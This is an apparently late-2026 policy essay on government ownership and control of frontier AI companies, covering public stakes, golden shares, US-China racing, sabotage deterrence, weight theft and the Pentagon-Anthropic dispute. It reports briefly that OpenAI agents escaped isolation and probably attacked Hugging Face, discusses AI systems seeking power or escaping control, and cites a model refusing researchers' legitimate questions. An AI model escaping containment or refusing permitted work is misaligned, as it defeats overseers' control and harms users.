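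OpenAI's reported idea is much smaller. Altman suggested that the leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times story that Engadget summarised in July. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reported to be seeking, 5 per cent of the company would be worth $70 billion, or about $200 in shares for each of roughly 340 million US residents. If the funds paid out 5 per cent of that each year, each person would get about $10 a year.

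The Trump administration has discussed public stakes without settling on a plan. In June, Trump said of the American public, "You make them a partnership in this revolution," Lichtenberg reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put any shares into investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

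Meanwhile, the government has bought into other industries. It owns stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. CBS names chip makers and mining firms among them but no developer of frontier AI models. Trump said in November that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading. A Cato analyst told CBS that the administration had acquired its stakes without approval from Congress. Democrats will control Congress in 2027 and are likely to investigate.

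### Profits without votes

A share can give its owner a claim on profits, a vote on decisions, or both. Anthropic separates the two almost completely, as NDTV Profit's account of its share classes shows. Strategic business partners, for example, can receive shares that carry a claim on profits but generally no vote. The table compares some of Anthropic's shares with two forms of public holding.

| Holding | Claim on profits | Say in decisions |
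|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's publicly traded shares | Yes | One vote each, but together a minority on general matters |
| Anthropic founders' special share | None | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| Anthropic trust's shares | None | Elect most of the directors |
| Sanders's public fund | 50% | Half of every class of shares, plus seats on the board |
| Government's golden share in US Steel | None | Veto over some decisions |

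If the US government received half of a company in non-voting shares, Americans would get half of any dividends, but the same people as before would decide what to train, when to release it and who could use it. They would also decide whether to pay dividends. They might instead spend every dollar on larger training runs for years, and the public could not vote to stop them. The share of profits that Forethought's consortium reserves for countries outside it would have the same weakness, as would Bostrom's wide shareholding if founders kept most of the votes.

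Sanders's bill avoids this by taking half of every class of shares. At Anthropic, the commission would presumably get a share equal to the founders' and half of the trust's class, which chooses most of the directors. With half of the votes, the commission could block a proposal that needed a majority but could not pass one on its own. For the same reason, the trust and the commission could deadlock over who should sit on the board.

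Taxation can also give the public a claim on profits but no vote in the company, whether or not the board decides to pay dividends. However, it works only if the state can still enforce its tax laws. If the company had become the dominant power that MacAskill and Hadshar describe, the state could do little to collect taxes or enforce shareholders' rights.

### When the regulator owns shares

Schneier on Security warns that a government with shares in AI companies would regulate them leniently. For example, if Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the public's stake would double too, so the public fund's managers would promote chip sales at home and abroad as eagerly as any private investor. The article also cites Norway's sovereign wealth fund, whose large stakes in oil companies do not seem to have made those companies greener.

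Norway is imperfect evidence because the country also depends on oil for taxes and jobs, so it might be just as reluctant to act on the climate if the fund owned no oil shares. Dependence on tax revenue also weakens the case for Schneier and Sanders's alternative, which includes taxing the energy that data centres use. A government that relied on such a tax would have a reason to want more data centres.

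A larger stake would change the government's incentives more. The federal tax on corporate profits is 21 per cent, so the government already collects $21 of every $100 in profit from a company that pays the full rate. A 5 per cent stake would add about $4 from the profits left after tax, so a stake that small would give the government little new reason to be lenient. Sanders's proposed 50 per cent stake would add almost $40, nearly tripling the government's interest in the company's profits.

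But share prices may influence politicians more than this calculation suggests, because they change every day. The government's stake in Intel, which cost $8.9 billion, peaked at $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. An official who stopped the release of an AI model could cause a loss of that size, and voters would see it the same day.

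Sanders's bill has some protections against this. It would forbid commissioners from owning shares in the companies and require the commission to publish its votes at least quarterly. The fund's representatives on company boards could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit, and investors could not sue them for it. But many voters would receive a yearly payment linked to share prices, and they might punish a commission that reduced it.

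American Action Forum, which favours free markets, worries instead that a single shareholder with the same goals in every competing company could lead them all to behave alike. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but the group doubts that anyone could enforce this. For people worried about catastrophic risk, some coordination would be an advantage. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down alone. An owner with half the votes in every company could ask them all to pause together, though the bill's ban might prevent this.

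A golden share is a special share that lets its holder block certain decisions but need not pay any profits. If it paid none, a government holding it would have a veto without a financial reason to be lenient. In an AI company, the veto might cover releasing a model above an agreed level of capability, moving the weights abroad or selling the company. Unlike a regulation, the veto could come from an agreement with the company, so the government would not have to wait for a new law.

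The veto's benefits would depend on how carefully officials used it. The Trump administration used its golden share to keep open a US Steel plant that has no obvious connection with national safety. A president could similarly block an AI release to punish a company that had criticised him, and if the veto came from a contract, there might be no public hearing or written reasons for a court to review. Congress could reduce this danger by giving the golden share to a commission like the one in Sanders's bill. The president could remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, provided that the courts upheld that protection.

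## How each choice would affect China and the theft of models

A golden share would let American officials halt a dangerous training run at an American company, but not at a Chinese one. Anyone deciding whether to halt an American run will want to know how soon China could build the same system and whether Chinese spies already have a copy.

### What a lead is worth

If China is six months behind, an American project can spend up to six months testing a new system and still finish first. Forethought's study of centralisation concludes that faster American progress now could therefore reduce racing later, because it would leave more time to slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when the danger is greatest.

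The argument for merging American projects is that they could pool their compute. Suppose five companies have equal numbers of chips, and the largest training run normally grows fourfold each year. A merged project could use five times as many chips for one run, an increase that would normally take about 14 months. The real gain would be smaller, because companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments.

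China could respond by merging its own projects. Suppose that without any mergers the United States would reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months and China in 30, and that an American merger would save the United States three months.

| What happens | US arrives | China arrives | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mergers | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| US merges, China does not respond | Month 21 | Month 30 | 9 months |
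| US merges, China also gains three months | Month 21 | Month 27 | 6 months |
| The same, but bureaucracy costs the US two months | Month 23 | Month 27 | 4 months |
| US merges, China steals the finished weights | Month 21 | Month 21 | None |

In the third row, the lead is the same as before the mergers, but both countries arrive three months sooner. Safety researchers and diplomats have three months less to work, and nobody has gained time to pause. Forethought thinks China might even merge its projects more efficiently than the United States. China might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

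Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would intensify the race with China without making an American victory much more likely. Aschenbrenner wants a national project to use part of its lead to work on safety, but a longer lead might go unused, because a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause development.

Competition at home also limits how long a company can pause. A company that is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor and eight months ahead of China can pause for only two months before it loses its lead. A national project with the same lead over China could pause for all eight months. The government could get the same result without merging the companies by ordering them all to pause at once, which would require a law and good enforcement.

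### How far behind China is

In September 2026 Trump said the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A month earlier, Schneier and Sanders had put Chinese and open-source developers only a few months behind. Both figures are estimates rather than measurements, and each suited its author's argument. Trump was explaining why he did not want to share American technology, and Schneier and Sanders were arguing that the leading companies had no lasting advantage.

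The estimates may also measure different things. A comparison of public models leaves out any that a company has trained but not released. A comparison of chips favours the United States, which had nearly five times as many as China in October 2025, according to the Oxford memo. That advantage could become more important if AI systems take over AI research, because every automated researcher needs chips. Harris and Harris reported in 2025 that the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek considered American export controls on chips the main limit on China's progress, although Chinese manufacturers seemed to be getting better at making their own.

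The size of the US lead over China affects which safety rules the United States can adopt without losing that lead. Amodei's proposed waiting period of up to 90 days would use up all of a three-month lead but only a sixth of an 18-month lead.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons to race to superintelligence are also reasons not to. They accept two premises from people who want to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

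If both premises are true, China has good reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. It might choose a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, hoping the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, countries that fell behind in such a race regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

They see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no one to race. The project might stay secret, but its construction sites, electricity use and purchases would probably reveal it. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Better protection against theft does not solve the problem either. Spies who copied the American work would help China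 keep up, but stopping them would give China more reason to attack.

If the same premises hold, the developers are also more likely to lose control of the AI. Slow improvement would give other countries time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires very sudden improvement. That would leave engineers little time to develop new ways to control the system, and a system able to defeat every army would be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. If the developers did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over China.

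Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. Their example gives each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets none. (Their table seems to swap these last two scores, because as printed it contradicts their explanation.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will too. Inspections would not have to be perfect to provide that much confidence.

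But the result depends a lot on how much a country values winning alone. If racing alone were worth 9 points, a country would need to be at least 50 per cent confident that the other would hold back before doing so itself. Above 10 points, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. A leader who thinks the project can avoid both a war and a loss of control might well value victory that highly. Katzke and Futerman have shown that such a leader needs to explain how the project would avoid both.

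Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to be able to recognise a superintelligence project by its enormous data centres, without learning many military secrets. This would be easier with a separate government project than with today's companies, which train their best models for ordinary customers. Centralisation could therefore help a treaty by putting the dangerous work in one place, provided the government let inspectors in. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspections would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute.

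Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They cite Russia's violations of a treaty on medium-range missiles and China's growing nuclear arsenal. Tamper-proof chips that report their own activity could reduce the need for trust, but they were still years away. This distrust is a serious obstacle to a treaty that limits training, but less of one to smaller agreements that both sides can check with satellites.

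### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that fear of sabotage could keep both countries from seeking dominance through AI, even without a treaty. They argue that no major power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. A threatened power would first spy on the project, then secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. They call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

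Nuclear deterrence needed deliberate upkeep. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's retaliation. For AI, Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest better espionage, inspections that do not reveal secret code, and off-switches that several countries control together. They also want states to improve their cyberattacks, so that they have less need to use bombs.

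This theory counts against a visible national project. A huge government site with the stated aim of beating China to superintelligence would give China a clear target and a reason to attack it. Private companies would look less threatening, although China would have little reason to care who owned a data centre if the AI inside could disarm China. A consortium with sites in several countries would be harder to stop, since China would have to attack all of them. That might deter an attack, but if China attacked anyway, a limited conflict could become a much wider war.

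For deterrence to work, each country must know when its rival has gone too far. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than supporters of deterrence admit. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show whether researchers have found a much better way to train the next model. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a related assumption, that countries can detect dangerous progress in time to stop it.

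*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that projects must also be secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing their models, yet open enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage. These aims conflict, and a project built to the standard that Harris and Harris want would be too secure for rival states to monitor and sabotage. The paper also questions whether slow-moving governments would develop the necessary sabotage methods in time.

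*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be one who does not. Deterrence would probably be temporary, because better chips and methods keep making AI progress easier. Each side might also build AI systems that strongly favoured that side and policed its rivals, which could make those systems more likely to seek power for themselves.

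Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to the debate, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that deterrence is a way to make that threat more stable. Their prediction is more convincing than their case for deterrence, because secret sabotage does not deter anyone who mistakes it for faulty equipment, and open sabotage could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

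### What Gladstone found in 2025

In November 2024 Harris and Harris visited an AI data centre worth about $2 billion with former special forces operators. One operator thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of the site. The site's security lead said repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The weakness would cost a few hundred thousand dollars to fix.

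The equipment itself also has weaknesses. The vast majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that a saboteur could use. One Taiwanese company makes about 70 per cent of the small chips that monitor servers' temperature and power supply. These chips attract spies because they keep working when the server is off and have privileged access to its other hardware.

A specialist who often works with the leading laboratories estimated for Harris and Harris that reaching the fourth level of a widely used five-level security standard would take at least 18 months to two years. The fifth level, meant to resist the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, would almost certainly require new data centres. A government that waited until superintelligence seemed close would probably not have time to build them.

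The laboratories had security problems too. A former OpenAI researcher said that two flaws together had made it possible to copy the company's most valuable weights undetected, and that managers had left the flaws unfixed for months. During an earlier investigation, which ended in early 2024, a researcher at one laboratory told Harris and Harris about a running joke there that it was the leading Chinese AI laboratory, because China was probably spying on everything it did. Securing the weights would also not stop people from passing on ideas about training. Researchers interviewed for the 2025 report believed that some ideas could make training ten times more efficient and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes.

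Most of these claims come from unnamed people, and the published report omits many of the technical details, so outsiders cannot check the most serious ones. The findings are also more than a year and a half old. Researchers said in 2025 that security had improved somewhat but was still far too weak to stop a state. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated escaped, which suggests that at least one leading company still had trouble sealing off its systems.

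### Fewer targets and stronger attacks

A single project would give thieves fewer places to attack. If each of five companies had an independent 5 per cent chance of having its best weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 23 per cent. A single project with the same security would have a 5 per cent chance, so merging would help unless it attracted attacks strong enough to raise that chance above 23 per cent. The advantage would be much smaller if the companies used the same vulnerable software, because a spy who got into one could probably get into the others.

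Forethought expects a single project to have more money for security and better access to government protection. The project would also attract stronger attacks, possibly before its defences were ready. If it grew very large, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have had. Forethought therefore thinks centralisation would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and motive to try harder.

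Requiring strict security at several companies would cost more than guarding one project, but it would avoid putting all of America's best work in one place, and the companies would have a strong financial reason to comply. Harris and Harris point out that destroying a secure site can also lead to theft, because the project must stop or move to a less secure site.

A consortium could make theft more likely, depending on what its members received. If nine countries each had a full copy of the weights and an independent 5 per cent chance of having it stolen each year, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be 37 per cent. With copies at only two sites, it would be about 10 per cent. Splitting the encrypted weights among the members might reduce the risk further. Members that used the model only over the internet would add much less risk but have less protection if the United States cut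 them off.

Staff are harder to keep separate than model weights. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union some of its best information on the Manhattan Project, came to Los Alamos with the British delegation. But Theodore Hall, an American physicist in the same laboratory, independently passed secrets to the Soviets too. Bringing in allies adds people who might become spies, and a consortium would depend on the vetting of its least careful member. An all-American project would still need to look for spies among its staff.

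### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold talks on AI in November. CBS News reports that they also planned an agreement on how their armed forces would communicate in a crisis. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the AI talks would cover testing advanced models before release, keeping humans in control and reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent had not said whether the incident channel was working yet.

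The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. The Chinese account was more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. None of these commitments would limit which models either country could train.

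Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed any global regulation that might restrain AI (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, his government had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. The two countries' trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

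Even a simple incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese computers, Washington would need to tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered it. If private companies ran the project, the government might not find out in time. OpenAI, for example, took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to discover that its agents were probably responsible. Officials running a national project might find out sooner, but China would have more reason to suspect that the attack was deliberate. In a consortium, an allied government with its own access to the records could confirm that the attack was an accident.

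## Whether a government can take over a working AI company

A national project would need the staff, models and computers of existing companies, and some of those companies might refuse. In 2026 the US government wanted to remove two restrictions from a contract with Anthropic, and even that demand, which was much less than a takeover, led to a dispute.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon was a satisfied customer of Anthropic until late 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance for its facilities and an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Its terms banned the military from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. But Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had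 no technical way to enforce the ban.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If the company refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

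Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington.

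Anthropic won the first round in California on 26 March, but on 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the judges gave more weight to the military's needs during a war (the United States was then fighting Iran) than to one company's financial losses. The final rulings also conflicted, partly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

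| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

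Lin found the government's evidence very thin. Its whole justification for its three actions was a four-page memo written after two of them. The government had also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivering it.

The appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic fixed the problem, so the incident is weak evidence about the military version. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion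 Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The government was still reasonably worried that a model refusing an order during a battle could get people killed, whatever its developer intended. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to what the military must be able to demand from a critical supplier. This concern is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but it does not justify banning contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

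On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Vincent (2026) reported that the department planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's systems by October (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 20 November Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the department did not use Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker (2026) (*"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*).

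Anthropic could afford to refuse. The whole $200 million agreement was worth about 1 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The wider ban did more harm, and the company says it lost billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Even so, it made the largest stock market debut on record while the designation was in force.

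The government could exclude Anthropic but did not make it accept the two uses. It also found Claude hard to give up. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, one of the replacement suppliers, says its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. These limits look much the same in principle as Anthropic's, though their exact wording may give the department more freedom.

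Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from. If a private company had a monopoly on frontier AI, he could not have said this, and the government would have had to accept the company's terms or force it to change them.

### The restriction on Fable 5

The government succeeded much faster in June 2026, when it had Anthropic restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. According to The Cairo Review, officials said they had found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards but provided no evidence or details.

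The legal basis is much less clear than in the Pentagon dispute. Export law is a plausible basis, since the Commerce Department was probably involved and can tell a company by letter that it needs a licence to supply a particular product to foreigners. A company with customers around the world and many foreign researchers might find it easiest to suspend access for everyone. Such a letter needs no new law or public hearing, so it could work within days.

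Anthropic also had less reason to resist in June than in February. In February the government had asked it to remove safeguards, but in June it was asking for more caution, and a company known for safety would have looked bad fighting that in court. The case therefore does not show that the government could as easily force a company to release a model or make it more dangerous.

With cloud companies' cooperation, a government might be able to stop an AI developer without seizing it. The Cairo Review predicts that cloud companies will become something like regulators, because they can see how customers use a model and could cut off the computers it runs on. Amazon, for example, provides cloud computing to Anthropic and owns nearly 15 per cent of its shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

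### What the law allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to secure supplies for the Korean War. It lets the president put government orders first, allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, pay for new production capacity and demand information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers of powerful models to report their safety tests and large computing clusters.

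The government could probably use the act to order the version of Claude that Anthropic already sold, and to have its order filled first. Removing Anthropic's two restrictions would be harder, because the regulations normally let a supplier refuse a buyer who rejects its usual terms of sale or wants something it does not supply. Anthropic could argue that the restrictions were usual terms. The government might reply that a restriction on military use is not a term of sale, or it might change the regulations.

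Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder still, because the government would be ordering a product that did not exist. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, adds that officials could not specify exactly what the retrained model should be like, because nobody fully understands how a model's abilities depend on the training that makes it refuse some requests. Hegseth did not carry out his threat, so the courts did not have to rule on these questions.

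The act also no longer allows the government to seize property, because Congress let that part of the original version lapse in 1953. Ackerman's plan to confiscate the AI companies under the act would therefore need a new law.

In April 1952, to prevent a strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do this. Congress had not authorised the seizure, and in 1947 it had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize companies in labour disputes. Courts still use Justice Robert Jackson's test from the case, which holds that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes.

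A president who took over Anthropic by order alone would probably lose in court too. But a 1948 law lets the president take possession of a plant that refuses an order for goods the armed forces need. Nobody knows whether a court would apply it to a company that sells access to software. *Youngstown* also only stops a president from acting without Congress, which could pass a new law within days in an emergency.

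A court victory might also come too late. The steel companies got their mills back in less than two months. If officials copied Anthropic's weights during a seizure of that length, no judge could be sure that they had deleted every copy.

### The price

When the government takes property, the Fifth Amendment usually requires it to pay the market value on the day of the taking. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, or $1.8 trillion including stock options and similar claims, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Congress authorised about $900 billion for national defence in the 2026 fiscal year. Buying Anthropic alone would therefore cost 1.4 to 2 times the annual defence budget, and buying OpenAI or Google's AI division would add to that cost.

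The cost would also depend on when the government took the company. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when trading opened that day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*, so taking it a few hours earlier could have cost about $200 billion more.

The government could borrow the money. At 4 per cent interest, a debt of $1.8 trillion would cost $72 billion a year, about 8 per cent of the defence budget. A country that believes its survival is at stake could afford that. But Anthropic's profits would not cover the interest soon. Mint reports that the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and that Goldman Sachs does not expect it to generate cash over a full year until 2030.

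A takeover would also leave the government with Anthropic's computing bills. These include up to $120.5 billion for capacity from SpaceX, which owns one of Anthropic's competitors, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. From early 2027, either company can cancel those agreements with 90 days' notice. Because Anthropic rents computing capacity, a government that seized the company would still have to deal with its suppliers.

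Taking only a copy of the weights might be cheaper than taking the whole company. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so the government would probably still owe compensation. But Anthropic would keep its staff, its customers and its own copy of the weights, so its loss would presumably be smaller than the company's full value.

The government could not expect to pay less by threatening to seize a company and waiting for its share price to fall, because courts generally ignore a drop caused by the expected seizure. But it usually owes nothing when a safety rule or a cancelled contract lowers a company's value, so regulation and contracts are far cheaper ways to gain control than buying the company.

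### Control without ownership

According to the soft nationalisation thesis, governments will therefore keep adding these cheaper controls instead of taking ownership. They might station inspectors in the companies or choose some of their managers. Both have American precedents. Nuclear regulators station permanent inspectors at power plants. In 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, but private investors kept their shares.

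The Fable 5 restriction fits the thesis well, because officials influenced a release without owning any part of the company. So does the voluntary testing that Trump ordered in June. The Pentagon dispute fits less well, because the government went almost immediately from negotiation to one of its harshest penalties, which ended the contracts that had given it some influence over Anthropic.

The designation may still give the government more influence over other companies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the Washington ruling could let agencies exclude any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with military needs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether this would include a logistics firm that refuses to send employees into a war zone without enough protection. Unless the full court reverses the ruling, every company that sells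 AI to the military has to consider the risk of exclusion before it refuses a contract term.

The Cairo Review lists four events that could push the government towards stronger control:

- a model with clearly dangerous abilities
- a major training run that officials discover too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough

Mythos was an early example of the first, and the reported use of Claude in the Iran war suggests that the third has begun. The government has still not taken over a leading developer, which supports the thesis so far.

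The thesis is hard to disprove, though, because its supporters can count almost any new rule as a step towards nationalisation. It would clearly be false if the government seized a leading company without first trying weaker controls, or if it gave up most of its controls as AI became more powerful. The thesis applies less clearly to public equity stakes, which can give a government ownership without much control.

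The controls the government used in 2026 were also much better at restricting a company's work than at directing it. Officials could limit access to a model and ban contractors from using it, but they did not make Anthropic build the model they wanted. Such controls may be enough for someone who mainly wants the state to prevent a dangerous release, but not for Aschenbrenner's project, which would need the companies' best researchers to work towards the government's goals.

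Even stopping things has a drawback. The Cairo Review warns that each new form of American control makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive, because Washington cannot easily cut off people who have already downloaded them.

### If the staff leave

If Congress authorised a seizure of Anthropic and paid $1.3 trillion for it, the price would be about $245 million per employee. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Shares Surge on Nasdaq Debut Reaching 1.44 Trillion Cap* gives the headcount as roughly 5,300. The employees would not be part of the purchase and could resign the next day.

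Jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier laboratory for a few years, thinks a government takeover could ruin the investment. There is no reliable recipe for training a leading model. Researchers make many decisions by judgement and sometimes cannot explain why an experiment worked. A handful of people can make the difference between a leading laboratory and an average one. They can move easily, because California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Many are also rich enough to care more about the company's mission than about another million dollars.

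Jhallard imagines a takeover that leaves the government in control of a company no longer at the frontier. In this scenario, the government forces a laboratory to retrain its model, and the work takes twice as long because employees stop working late and do more paperwork to protect themselves. Three or four senior people leave within a month, and managers have to reorganise their teams. Investors worry about political risk, so the company struggles to pay for its computers. The government rescues it but demands board seats and security clearances, which slow it down further. Customers leave, and the company loses the data that helped it improve the next model.

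The events of 2026 tested only the early part of this scenario. Investors stayed with Anthropic despite the political risk, and its revenue kept growing quickly. But the company was resisting the government, which may have made employees more loyal. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They might react very differently if their own employers had to do what Anthropic refused to do.

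Compensation could make the problem worse. Employees often stay at a company because they will receive more of its shares later. Buying all the shares for cash would make many employees rich at once and remove that reason to stay. The government could offer large bonuses instead, but jhallard notes that Meta hired researchers from its competitors for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up by early 2026.

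Supporters of a takeover can point to the Manhattan Project, which recruited many of the best physicists in the country. Most of them stayed after it became clear that Germany would not build a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos in late 1944, was a rare exception. The Army also assigned drafted soldiers with technical training to the laboratory. But the scientists had joined a new project during a war that most of them supported, and many returned to their universities after the war. AI researchers whose company the government had just seized might be less willing to stay.

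The government could also restrict where employees work. During the Second World War, the War Manpower Commission made it hard for workers in essential industries to change jobs without permission. Congress could bring back a similar system or classify the researchers' knowledge, so they could not legally use it at a competitor. This would need a new law, because the Defense Production Act's power to prioritise contracts does not cover employment contracts. Such restrictions could stop a competitor from gaining the expertise the seized company had lost. But they could not make anyone do good research, and outside military service, the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude would make it very difficult to force people to work at all.

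AI could weaken the argument about staff more than either of these measures would. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work. If the trend continues, the company's ability will depend less on staff, who can leave, and more on weights and computers, which a government can seize.

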